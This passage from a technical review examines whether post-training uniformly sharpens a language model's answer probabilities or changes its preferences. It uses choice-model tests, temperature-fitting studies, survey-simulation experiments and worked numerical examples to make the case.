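3. a model of both groups together with the same utilities, with log-likelihood LP
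4. a model of both groups with the same utilities, except that one positive number multiplies all those of the second group, with log-likelihood LS

To test whether the groups have the same preferences, the researcher calculates −2[LS − (L1 + L2)]. If the result is larger than expected by chance, the researcher concludes that the groups have different preferences and stops. Otherwise, the researcher calculates −2(LP − LS) to test whether the groups differ in scale.

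For language models, the groups would be sampled answers from the base and tuned models, and the utilities would be the log-odds of the options. A hundred questions with four options each have 300 independent log-odds. Fitting a separate set for each model takes 600 parameters, while fitting one shared set with a relative scale takes 301, so the test of equal preferences has 299 degrees of freedom. Sawtooth Software gives a different rule, the number of utilities plus one, which would be 301 here. The parameter count is easier to defend because it gives zero for a single pair of options, where a change of scale can explain any difference in the size of the lead if the same option leads in both models. With hundreds of log-odds, the choice of rule hardly matters.

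The test suits interfaces that return only text, if each option appears often enough in the samples. It is less useful for open-weight models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. With unlimited samples, even a trivial difference in preferences becomes statistically significant, so the noise floor is a better standard than significance.

Sawtooth Software notes that the procedure can never show that two groups differ in both preferences and scale. For example, *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* found that preferences differed between participants in South Africa and Zimbabwe. The researchers therefore couldn't test for a difference in scale, and they modelled the two countries separately.

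An extra assumption can get around the problem. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compares Scotland and Sweden, estimated the difference in scale by assuming that people in both countries cared equally about the purpose of the research. Researchers studying language models could similarly fit the temperature on questions that raters probably never considered, such as preferences between colours, and then apply it to political questions. The estimate would be unreliable if the assumption were false. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in a working paper on choice models, cite a warning from Hess and Rose that differences in scale and in preferences may remain hard to separate even when a model includes both.

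### What each result allows a researcher to conclude

The table applies when the answer letters held most of the probability in both models and the researcher chose the topics and noise threshold in advance.

| Residual on held-out questions | Plot of the log-odds | Rank reversals beyond noise | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the noise floor and far below uniform | One line through the origin, with a slope above 1 | No more than between two wordings | Uniform sharpening describes the change on these questions in this format |
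| Between the noise floor and uniform | A clear line, with some points far from it | A few, on identifiable questions | Sharpening accounts for much of the change, but preferences on those questions changed too |
| Near the noise floor only with a temperature for each topic | Lines with different slopes | No more than between two wordings | Tuning kept the order but sharpened some topics more than others |
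| Well above the noise floor | A line that misses the origin | Mostly where the base model was closely divided | Tuning moved answers towards one side, and any estimate of sharpening depends on an assumption |
| Near or above uniform | No clear line | Many | Preferences changed, and the amount of sharpening is unknown |
| Any value, if the noise floor is near uniform | Base log-odds clustered around zero | Too few large leads to count | None, because the base model's preferences are too weak to test |

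### Models trained towards one side

A good way to check these tests is to apply them to models whose preferences researchers changed on purpose. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained twelve copies of a model, one towards each side of six cultural dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions with one answer for each side, and tested the copies on held-out questions.

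They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, RLHF to Llama-3.1, and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. Their "base model" is the model each training run started from. GPT-4.1 mini was already a tuned assistant, so these experiments show the effects of one-sided training but not what changes between a pretrained model and its first tuned version.

After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama copies favoured the side they had learned on almost every held-out question, including questions about work and family, two subjects absent from the training. They did so even when the starting model leaned the other way, as it did for one of the two copies in five of the six dimensions. Sharpening the same starting model can't produce two copies with opposite answers, so the rank test detects the change.

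Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposite majorities. Before training, the model took the liberal position on 82% of the held-out political questions. After training, the two copies took their own group's position on an average of 93%. Neither copy can exceed 100%, so the conservative copy reached at least 86%, up from 18%. Its most likely answer therefore changed on at least 68% of the questions.

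The copy that learned the position the model already favoured is harder to classify. Suppose a starting model is split 70% to 30% in favour of one side on every question, and training makes the split 99% to 1%. A temperature of 5.4 recovers the original split, so the change looks like uniform sharpening, even though the researchers taught the model to choose that side. Training the other copy to 99% on the opposite side makes the best temperature infinite, which produces an even split and doesn't recover the original preference. Real starting models are more divided on some questions than on others. This makes the first copy easier to identify, because no single temperature can turn the same 99% to 1% split back into different splits.

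RLHF with a strong KL penalty produced a more ambiguous result. Dierking and colleagues tried values of β from 0.2 down to 0.001, where a larger β here means a stronger penalty. With β at 0.2, the copies favoured the side they were trained on in 52% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected if training had no effect. With β at 0.02, they did so in 90%. At 0.1, both copies ended on the side the starting model had already favoured in four of the dimensions. Someone who compared only the most likely answers could have concluded that training had not changed the model's preferences.

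The formula for the RLHF optimum explains part of this. It adds the difference in reward, divided by β, to the starting log-odds. For the copy trained to value competition and status, the median difference was 0.08. With β at 0.1, this adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which can overturn a lead of up to about 69% to 31%. With β at 0.005, it adds 16, which can overturn almost any lead, and the copy did change sides at that setting. The copy trained to accept hierarchy fits the formula less well. Its median difference was 0.42, which should have overturned leads of up to 98% to 2% with β at 0.1, but it did not change sides. Training may not have reached the optimum.

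The measurements at these settings are also weak, because with β at 0.1 the RLHF copies put an average of only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters. The results for stronger training are more reliable. Among RLHF copies trained with β at 0.02 or below that kept at least half their probability on the letters, 97% to 99% of the answers were on the trained side. Free-text answers moved the same way. But Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

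DPO moved GPT-4.1 mini almost completely to the trained side at every penalty strength tested. Disagreement among the simulated raters mattered only when they were split almost evenly. With the weakest RLHF penalty, the model gave the trained answer on 93% of questions when 75% of raters favored it, about the same as when the raters were unanimous, and on 70% when 55% favored it.

One-sided training also weakened the models' ability to follow instructions about which side to take. Before supervised fine-tuning, on 88% of held-out questions, Llama could answer from either side when told to. Afterwards it could do so on 0.9%, because it chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. A higher temperature would have made it give the other answer more often, but would never have made that answer the more likely one. Further training on recognising which answer matched which view raised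 the figure to 95%, but without an instruction the models still favoured the trained side on 90% of questions.

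## What studies found when they raised or fitted the temperature

Researchers have often raised or fitted the temperature of tuned models, but usually to bring the models' answers closer to the truth or to people's opinions. A closer match to either doesn't show that the base model's opinions have been recovered. Several of these experiments are still useful for studying uniform sharpening, because they show whether tuning changed the model's ranking of the options.

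### Correct answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic's models were right as often as their confidence implied. The largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Versions of these models fine-tuned with RLHF seemed very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. At that temperature, a confidence of 95% in one of two options becomes 76%, and 99% becomes 86%.

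One temperature worked on all three evaluations, which is some evidence for uniform sharpening. But two models can both be well calibrated and still disagree about many questions. Suppose a base model answers ten yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence and gets seven right. Its tuned version answers with 90% confidence and also gets seven right, but it misses a different three. A temperature of 2.6 lowers the tuned model's confidence to 70%, which makes it calibrated, but the two models still favour opposite answers on six of the ten questions.

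Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment, and they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Training methods have changed a lot since 2022, so a temperature of 2.5 is not a useful default for current models.

They also mention that Bai and colleagues found in the same year that RLHF models had a gender bias score very similar to that of a base model at a lower temperature. This is closer to a test of uniform sharpening, since it compares a tuned model with a cooled base model and doesn't depend on correct answers. However, the two models could have the same score even if they are biased on different items.

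### Human opinions

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) fitted temperatures to survey answers. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA and 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, which combines surveys from many countries. They also asked 346 people to rate, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to read books chosen by the *New York Times*. The models had to predict how a group, such as Republicans or women, had answered. Some prompts gave only a persona (such as "simulate an answer from a group of Democrats"), and others also included the group's real answers to five similar questions.

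The score was the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the group's, averaged over questions and groups. Anthropic's interface didn't provide log-probabilities, so the temperature results cover only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B Instruct. Meister and colleagues fitted one temperature for each combination of dataset and prompt type, using the same human answers they used for scoring, so the results should be close to the best that temperature scaling can achieve.

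Averaged over the three datasets and two kinds of prompt, the fitted temperatures reduced the distance from 0.550 to 0.273 for GPT-4, from 0.455 to 0.296 for GPT-3.5, and only from 0.495 to 0.469 for Llama. The uniform baseline's distance was 0.363, so after scaling, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline and Llama did much worse.

The separate results show where temperature helped. "None" means that the prompt named no group.

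| Questions | Prompt | Uniform | GPT-4, T = 1 | GPT-4, fitted | Llama, T = 1 | Llama, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | None | 0.381 | 0.714 | 0.451 | 0.688 | 0.661 |
| OpinionQA | Persona | 0.381 | 0.507 | 0.224 | 0.460 | 0.417 |
| OpinionQA | Persona and examples | 0.381 | 0.491 | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.394 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Persona | 0.486 | 0.508 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.546 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Persona and examples | 0.486 | 0.461 | 0.280 | 0.449 | 0.437 |
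| Books | None | 0.223 | 0.689 | 0.323 | 0.638 | 0.606 |
| Books | Persona | 0.223 | 0.682 | 0.330 | 0.525 | 0.430 |
| Books | Persona and examples | 0.223 | 0.650 | 0.285 | 0.629 | 0.593 |

When GPT-4 was prompted with a persona, temperature scaling moved its answers to the OpinionQA questions from worse than uniform to much better than uniform. Flattening alone could only have reduced the distance to 0.381, the uniform distribution's distance. GPT-4's original probabilities must therefore have contained useful information about which answers each group preferred, but its overconfidence in the leading option hid it. On the book data, GPT-4 remained worse than uniform with every prompt.

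These results concern people's opinions. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's base model, and the study didn't test Llama's, so neither result shows whether temperature scaling recovered the answers the model would have given before tuning.

### Fits that missed the minimum

Some of the fitted scores in the table can't be true minimums. A search over temperatures that includes 1 and very high values should never end with a score worse than the unscaled model's or the uniform baseline's. But the fitted score is worse than at least one of these in four of GPT-4's eight rows and seven of Llama's. With a persona on GlobalOpinionQA, fitting raised Llama's distance from 0.462 to 0.546.

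Meister and colleagues report that temperature scaling helped the GPT models much more than Llama, but they don't explain why the fits did worse than these simple alternatives. One possible cause is that OpenAI lists probabilities for only the top tokens. If the researchers gave a probability of zero to any option missing from that list, raising the temperature would have spread the probability over only the listed options.

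But missing probabilities can't explain why the temperature fitted for Llama did worse than a temperature of 1. The search may have covered a range that left out 1, or stopped at a local minimum, since total variation can have several. The researchers may also have fitted and scored on slightly different sets of answers. The published description is too brief to tell which explanation is right.

The best score in each row shows roughly what a working temperature search would have found. If every option had nonzero probability, Llama's average would have been at most 0.351 and GPT-4's at most 0.246. Llama would then have done slightly better than the uniform baseline, but mostly because a high temperature makes its answer distribution nearly uniform. The published 0.469 is therefore poor evidence that Llama's opinions are unusually hard to correct by adjusting the temperature.

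The error also affects the comparison with asking a model for the distribution directly. When Meister and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write down the percentage of the group that would choose each option, its average distance was 0.229. This is lower than the published temperature-scaled score of 0.273, even though the temperature was fitted using the human answers. With a working search, the gap would be at most 0.017 and could disappear. For Llama, the written percentages scored 0.244, so the gap is larger even when measured from 0.351.

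A simpler experiment shows that a model can approximate a distribution in writing and still put too much probability on one option when asked for a single answer. The model was told the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked to simulate a flip. The log-probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the stated chances, and temperature scaling brought them closer. Without any scaling, the model came much closer to the stated chances when it wrote out the probabilities or produced 30 flips in a row.

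Calibration improved more than the match to human distributions did. GPT-4's calibration error on the survey questions fell from 0.28 to 0.07, but its average distance from the human distributions was still 0.273. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a calibration score, as they did in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simulation.

### Higher temperatures where people agree

Raising the temperature can make a model's answers less like people's on questions that people mostly agree about. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* tested GPT-3.5 on three collections of messages that annotators had labelled as offensive or abusive. It used 101 messages from each collection and sampled ten yes-or-no answers per message at each temperature. The table gives the average total variation distance between the model's answers and the annotators' votes.

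| Dataset | Messages with unanimous annotators | T near 0 | T = 0.8 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement | 42% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| HS-Brexit | 69% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The highest temperature improved results most on the dataset where annotators disagreed most, and worsened them on the one where they agreed most. A model that simply became less certain about everything would show the same pattern. The study doesn't report a uniform baseline or fit a temperature, so it can't separate a general loss of certainty from the recovery of useful preferences.

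The differences are also small for samples of this size. With ten answers per message, the estimated probabilities can change only in steps of ten percentage points, and most ConvAbuse messages had only two or three annotators. The results also depend on the measure, since cross-entropy was worse at a temperature of 2 than near zero on all three datasets. On HS-Brexit, for example, it rose from 0.25 to 0.52.

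The paper concludes that sampling at higher temperatures gives distributions closer to human opinion. This is reasonable for MD-Agreement, but the evidence for the other two datasets is weak or suggests the opposite. The paper also reports a few messages for which the model's entropy matched the annotators' but its probabilities were very different from theirs, so the problem with matching entropy occurs in real data as well as in constructed examples.

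A second method in the study averaged the log-probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned. Its results were almost the same at every temperature, and on ConvAbuse the distance was 0.08 at all three settings. This is probably because the interface reported the log-probabilities before applying the temperature. Anyone who changes the temperature and then reads these log-probabilities could therefore wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

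### Randomness and differences between people

In many studies, researchers give a model descriptions of different people and combine its answers into a simulated population. Answers in this population can vary because the model spreads probability over several answers for each person, and because its distribution differs from person to person. For numerical answers, the total variance is the average variance within each person's distribution plus the variance of the people's mean answers.

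Raising the temperature mainly adds the first kind of variance, and it can reduce the second. Suppose half the simulated people have a 90% chance of answering "yes" to a question and the other half have a 10% chance. A temperature of 3 changes these chances to 68% and 32%. The population is still evenly split and its total variance hasn't changed, but the difference between the two halves has shrunk from 80 percentage points to about 35.

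*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* found that the entropy of Llama 3.1 70B's answers rose from 1.24 to 2.01 bits, with no change of temperature, when the prompt included a real person's answers to a personality questionnaire. The entropy of real respondents' answers was 2.20 bits. Most of the missing variation therefore returned once the simulated people differed from one another.

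The paper claims that raising the temperature never produces a comparable improvement. The experiment it cites for this measures how closely the correlations between questionnaires in the simulated population match the real ones, not entropy. It tests each model at its default temperature and with increases of 0.2 and 0.4.

| Model | Default temperature | Error at default | Error at +0.2 | Error at +0.4 |
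|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.8 | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.314 |

The error rose for all three models. Correlations depend on consistent differences between people, and random answers obscure those differences. A higher temperature could therefore make a population's entropy more realistic but its correlations less so. The highest temperature tested was only 1.4, and each of the six correlations came from 40 simulated people, so the results are weak evidence of what a fitted temperature would do.

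Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate variation between people from variation in one person's answers. They asked models with 7 billion parameters which colour they associated with each of 199 words, and collected two answers from each of 150 simulated people. If two people's answers differ more than one person's two answers do, the population contains real differences in how people think of the word. In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

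The researchers tested each model at its default temperature and at 1.5 and 2.0, and separately varied the prompts. On the colour task, raising the temperature and varying the prompts both increased their measure of diversity, but the estimated effect of prompts was about three times as large (0.294 compared with 0.093). Both effects were very small compared with the human score of 15.82. On the similarity task, higher temperatures slightly reduced diversity.

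The design made a large benefit from temperature unlikely, because all the simulated people in the temperature experiments received the same prompt. Their answers were therefore draws from the same distribution, and raising the temperature would make every person more random without making any of them consistently different from the others. The finding is a good reason not to use temperature to imitate a varied population, but the experiments didn't test whether temperature can undo the effects of tuning on a single distribution.

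Murthy and colleagues mostly compared instruction-tuned models with preference-tuned ones, and found that the preference-tuned models were usually less diverse. Their results don't show how either kind differs from a true base model, because the only one they tested, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that they left it out. Some of the other models had the same problem at high temperatures.

### A temperature sweep that stopped at 1

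*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) makes the most direct claim that temperature can't restore lost variety. Ziaei gave models descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries and asked them to answer six questions as those respondents. The descriptions were about 60 words and covered age, sex, religion, trust and general values. For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people vary as much as the real ones.

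Two models that Ziaei had trained with DPO on other World Values Survey questions gave answers that varied too little. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51 for a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family, and from 0.62 to 0.65 for Qwen 3.5 9B. The average Wasserstein distance from the human distributions hardly changed for either model.

In Ziaei's experiment, sampling at a temperature of 1 gave nearly the same results as always choosing the most likely answer. Ziaei acknowledges that the study didn't test temperatures above 1 or measure the models' logits, and limits the claim to the range tested.

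The effect of a temperature above 1 would have depended on probabilities that the study didn't record. At a temperature of 1, 3.7% of the Tulu model's answers differed from those at 0. If the model had given one option a probability of 96.3% and another 3.7% on every question, a temperature of 3 would have raised the share of changed answers to about 25%. If it had given one option 99.99% on most questions and been closely divided on a few, the same temperature would have changed far fewer answers.

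Even a large rise in the ratio would not have been good evidence of recovery, because a few distant answers can increase a standard deviation considerably. In another experiment, Ziaei replaced about 5% of the Tulu model's answers with answers from a version of Qwen that had not yet had its survey training. This raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 on the questions and respondents held out for testing, more than any temperature in the sweep had done. The extra variety came from a different model family, so it can't have been a recovery of opinions held by Tulu's base model.

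### Llama before and after tuning

Ziaei's comparison of a base model with its tuned versions is a better test of uniform sharpening than the temperature sweep. The Allen Institute for AI made the Tulu 3 models from Llama 3.1 70B in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ziaei tested the base model and the model from each stage before any training on the survey. The last two columns separate five rich Western countries from the other seven.

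| Model | Exact answers predicted | Spread ratio, all countries | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread, and the later stages changed it little. Ziaei took all these answers at a temperature of 0, so each model gave only its most likely answer for each simulated person. The spread therefore comes entirely from differences between the people described in the prompts. The ratio doesn't measure how confident the model was, so the halving is not evidence of sharpening.

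The fall in the ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 means that the leading answer changed for many simulated people. If tuning had only sharpened the answers uniformly, the base and tuned models would have given identical answers at a temperature of 0, and all four ratios would have been the same. The 95% interval for the fall is 0.58 to 0.74, so chance variation between questions and countries is unlikely to explain it.

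This is evidence against uniform sharpening, but Ziaei gave the base model a plain completion prompt and the tuned models a chat prompt, and chat templates can narrow a model's answers by themselves. The base model's top answers may also have led the others by too little to mean much, and always choosing the top answer would exaggerate the effect of reversing such small leads. The published results don't include the probabilities needed to check this.

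The theory that raters' taste for familiar text causes the sharpening concerns preference training, but here the large change came from supervised fine-tuning, before DPO began. DPO may still have made the model more confident in its leading answers, but a test at a temperature of 0 couldn't detect that.

The base model's ratios were almost identical for the Western countries and the others, but after supervised fine-tuning the ratio was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. Tuning apparently changed the leading answers more for some populations than for others. A single average over all twelve countries would hide this difference, as would a temperature fitted mainly to questions about Americans.

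### Fitting a tuned model to its own base

None of these studies fits a preference-tuned model to its own base model on opinion questions and reports both the residual and the rank reversals. The closest published work uses other kinds of questions. The confidence-calibration method described earlier fits a tuned model to its pre-trained version, but only on factual questions where the two models' answers agree. The study of reasoning that tested for a single power started from a fine-tuned model, not a base model.

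The Llama and Tulu models would suit the missing experiment because their weights are public for every stage of training. Researchers could give all four models the same plain prompt, record the probability of every answer to the World Values Survey questions, then fit one temperature for each tuned model and test it on other questions. If the reversals implied by Ziaei's results still exceeded the prompt noise, they would confirm that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's preferences. If they disappeared, the chat prompt would be the likelier cause. Fitting the DPO model to the supervised one as well would show whether preference training sharpened the answers further, which the existing results can't show.

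## What the result says about the model's values

A study may find that tuning sharpened a model's answers uniformly, so that its most likely answers are the same as before but it gives the less likely ones less often. People can still disagree about whether the model's values changed, because that depends on whether the spread of its answers is part of its values.

### Confidence or substance

One view is that sharpening only makes a model more confident, so researchers should correct for it before they compare values. Changing the temperature leaves the model's weights alone, and if the spread of its answers were part of its values, the same model would have different values at temperatures 0.5 and 2. Choice modelling supports this view, since Swait and Louviere treated two groups as having the same preferences if their utilities differed only by a common factor. The correction is also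 useful in practice, because sharpening alone can shift a model's average on an agreement scale.

Some of the lost spread may have been noise. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset whose raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to random error. If so, sharpening can act like a majority vote, which cancels out individual mistakes.

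The opposing view is based on what users see. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Raising these shares to the fifth power gives the minimum wage 99%, while lower taxes falls from 100,000 answers in a million to about 200. The order stays the same, and a temperature of 5 would restore the original shares exactly. But users would almost never get the fourth answer, and many couldn't raise the temperature because several leading models now ignore that setting.

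A base model learns from many writers, so a split between two answers may reflect a disagreement among people. If it does, sharpening removes some people's opinions. If the two answers are just different ways of saying the same thing, little is lost. Splits on survey questions about guns or taxes are usually closer to real disagreement, so uniform sharpening changes the mix of answers people get from the model on these questions, even though the same answers remain most likely.

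The correction also requires a standard for how spread out the model's answers should be. Raising a tuned model's temperature until its answers resemble the base model's assumes that the base model's spread is right, but that spread depends on which texts the developer collected. Fitting the temperature to a human survey would give a different value, and that choice isn't neutral either.

### Answers that present several views

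Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that the apparent loss of variety is mostly harmless. They say tuning removes unhelpful responses and combines the useful content of several others into one longer answer. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 50 open-ended questions and 434 short questions about controversial topics, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth. On the open-ended questions, when a base response contained information that the chat response lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base response as unhelpful.

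For each controversial question, GPT-4 sorted five responses from each model into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side. The chat model's responses were about eleven times as long, and most of them presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers several.

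If "both" counts as a single answer, a model that always presents both sides has zero entropy, which would indicate a complete loss of variety. Sharpening doesn't explain the change, because "both" went from a rare answer to the most common one. A multiple-choice test would usually miss this change, since few surveys offer "both" as an option. The model has to pick a side, and its choice may be a poor guide to how it would answer an open-ended question.

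Lake and colleagues found no evidence that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints on these questions. But they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they set aside the subjective, identity-related questions that Santurkar and colleagues studied. The findings are a good reason to collect free-text answers alongside lettered ones, but the findings don't show that a narrow distribution over survey options is harmless.

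An answer that presents both sides can also leave out views that people hold or include views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring coverage, the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people actually hold. If people hold four views on a question and an answer presents two of them plus one that nobody holds, its coverage is 50% and its validity is 67%.

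Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to separate the removal of bad answers from a narrowing of the good ones. They generated 16 answers per prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured the variety in meaning among all the answers, then among only the correct ones. If tuning had only removed errors, the correct answers would have stayed as varied. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained among the correct answers. In mathematics the figure was 57% to 64%, and on two programming tests it was 38% and less than 10%.

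Lake and colleagues' explanation works well for some tasks and badly for others. The method can't be used on opinions, because opinions have no correct answer. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the version of Olmo trained to reason before answering lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their measures which perspectives disappeared.

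### A base model with two viewpoints

Lake and colleagues also argue that tuning mostly selects from responses the base model could already give. They gave the base Llama 2 some example answers and a summary of the chat model's response. The closest of its five responses shared almost as many words with the chat response as two chat responses shared with each other. This evidence is limited because the summary already contained much of the chat response's content. But selection is a plausible account of tuning, and it is a problem for the temperature test because selecting one viewpoint can look like sharpening.

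Suppose a base model learned from writers with two viewpoints, L and R, who answer two questions with these probabilities:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint L | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Viewpoint R | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Base model, 50% L and 50% R | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| Base model, 80% L and 20% R | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.42, 0.58) |

If tuning keeps only L from the equal mixture, the leading option on question 1 rises from 55% to 90%, which a temperature of 11 would undo. On question 2, the base model favours the first option by 60% to 40%, but the tuned model favours the second by 70% to 30%. Removing R caused both changes, but a researcher would report sharpening from question 1 alone and changed preferences from question 2 alone. The best single temperature for both questions is about 55, and it recovers only 1% of the base model's distance from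 uniform.

When both viewpoints favour the same option, removing R can't reverse the order. When they favour different options, the order stays the same only if L leans more strongly than R. If each is equally likely to lean more strongly, about half of these disputed questions will show a reversal. The chance of seeing no reversals is then one in four with two disputed questions, and below one in a thousand with ten. A study therefore needs plenty of questions on which people disagree.

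The loss of a viewpoint is harder to detect in the 80% mixture. If tuning again keeps only L, it completely removes R, which produced a fifth of the base model's answers, but neither question shows a reversal. The best shared temperature is 2.0, which turns the tuned model's answers into (0.75, 0.25) and (0.40, 0.60). Recovery is 99%, so the change looks like a clear case of uniform sharpening. More questions would help here too. Removing R changes the answers little where the viewpoints agree and a lot where they don't, so the slope would vary from question to question.

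A researcher can also detect the loss by asking both questions in one conversation. If the base model keeps to one viewpoint throughout, its first answer helps to predict its second. In the 80% mixture, the base model would choose the first option on question 2 in 33% of conversations if it had chosen the first option on question 1, and in 70% if it had chosen the second. The tuned model at a temperature of 2 would choose it about 40% of the time in either case. Raising the temperature therefore nearly restores the percentages on each question but does not restore viewpoint R. Real base models may not keep to a viewpoint this consistently, so the researcher should first check that the base model's answers are linked.

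A good fit therefore doesn't identify what caused the narrowing. Removing a minority viewpoint can produce nearly the same numbers as raters' preference for familiar text, or as deliberate training towards the side the model already favoured. Two Olmo 3 models reached similar results in different ways. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. The version that answers directly lost 38% by the end of that stage and another 23% during DPO. The two finished with 38% and 34% of the original variety. The difference could be seen only by measuring the intermediate models, which the developer had released.

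### Asking the model to describe a distribution

When raising the temperature fails to recover the base model's answers, the tuned model may still be able to express the missing opinions if prompted differently. Verbalised sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their theory of typicality bias, prompts the model for several responses and a probability for each. A tuned model usually gives its most likely reply to any prompt. That reply is a stock joke when the model is asked for one joke, but it has to contain several jokes when the model is asked for a distribution.

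Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems, using the Tulu 3 models made from Llama 3.1 70B. They scored variety by how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalised sampling, it stayed near 30% at every stage. After DPO, verbalised sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary prompt.

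The 66.8% figure measures how much the poems differ from one another, not whether they resemble the base model's poems. Like matching entropy, it doesn't check which options hold the probability. A better test for this purpose had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states and give their probabilities. On average, these probabilities were close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. This test does check which options hold the probability, although a model could do well on it just by knowing which states are large.

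Verbalised sampling can move a model's last-ranked answer up, which temperature can't do, because the new prompt gives the model a new distribution. Zhang and colleagues also found that the method still improved the balance of variety and quality when they varied the temperature between 0.4 and 1.4. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a similar gap between asking a model for a single choice and asking it to write out probabilities. When Llama 3.3 70B chose destinations for flights from Indianapolis, its single choices and its written probabilities were far apart at a temperature of 0.2 and almost as far apart at 1.0.

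*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a study from July 2026, tested the gap between describing and sampling on opinion questions. GPT-4o answered 100 OpinionQA questions in the roles of 100 invented respondents, and its combined answers were an average total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. When a single prompt asked it to estimate how people had answered, the average distance was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where its estimates were least accurate, they were closer to Pew's results than its role-played answers were.

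Raising the temperature wouldn't have closed the gap. In a simpler task from the same study, the researchers told the model to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. On some tasks of this kind, the log-odds between the top two options exceeded 14. Getting a 70% to 30% split from log-odds of 14 takes a temperature of about 17, but the interface allowed at most 2. On the opinion questions, a temperature of 1.5 reduced the distance from Pew's results by only 0.015, while varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the respondent's description reduced it by 0.112. The varied prompts also made the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans more like the real ones, so they added more than noise.

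These results show that the model can accurately describe how Americans divide on the questions. They don't show that it leans the way the average American does, because the prompt asked about other people, and even a committed partisan can predict how opponents will vote. They also don't show that the descriptions recover the base model's opinions, because the comparison was with Pew data, not the base model's answers. A researcher who wants to use descriptions to study tuning should compare them with both the base model's answers and a human survey. If they match the survey but not the base model, the tuned model is reporting information about the public.

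A model's failure to describe the distribution is weak evidence about its values. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tried verbalised sampling on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and for 46 of 100 target distributions the model wrote a list in which every probability was zero. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with human behaviour, most general-purpose models described human distributions better than they simulated them. Special training can reverse this pattern. Centaur-70B, which was trained on behavioural data, ranked second at simulating the distributions and last at describing them.

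### Restoring layers from the base model

Researchers with access to the weights can undo part of the tuning directly. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) took tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B and replaced a run of consecutive layers in each with the same layers from its base model.

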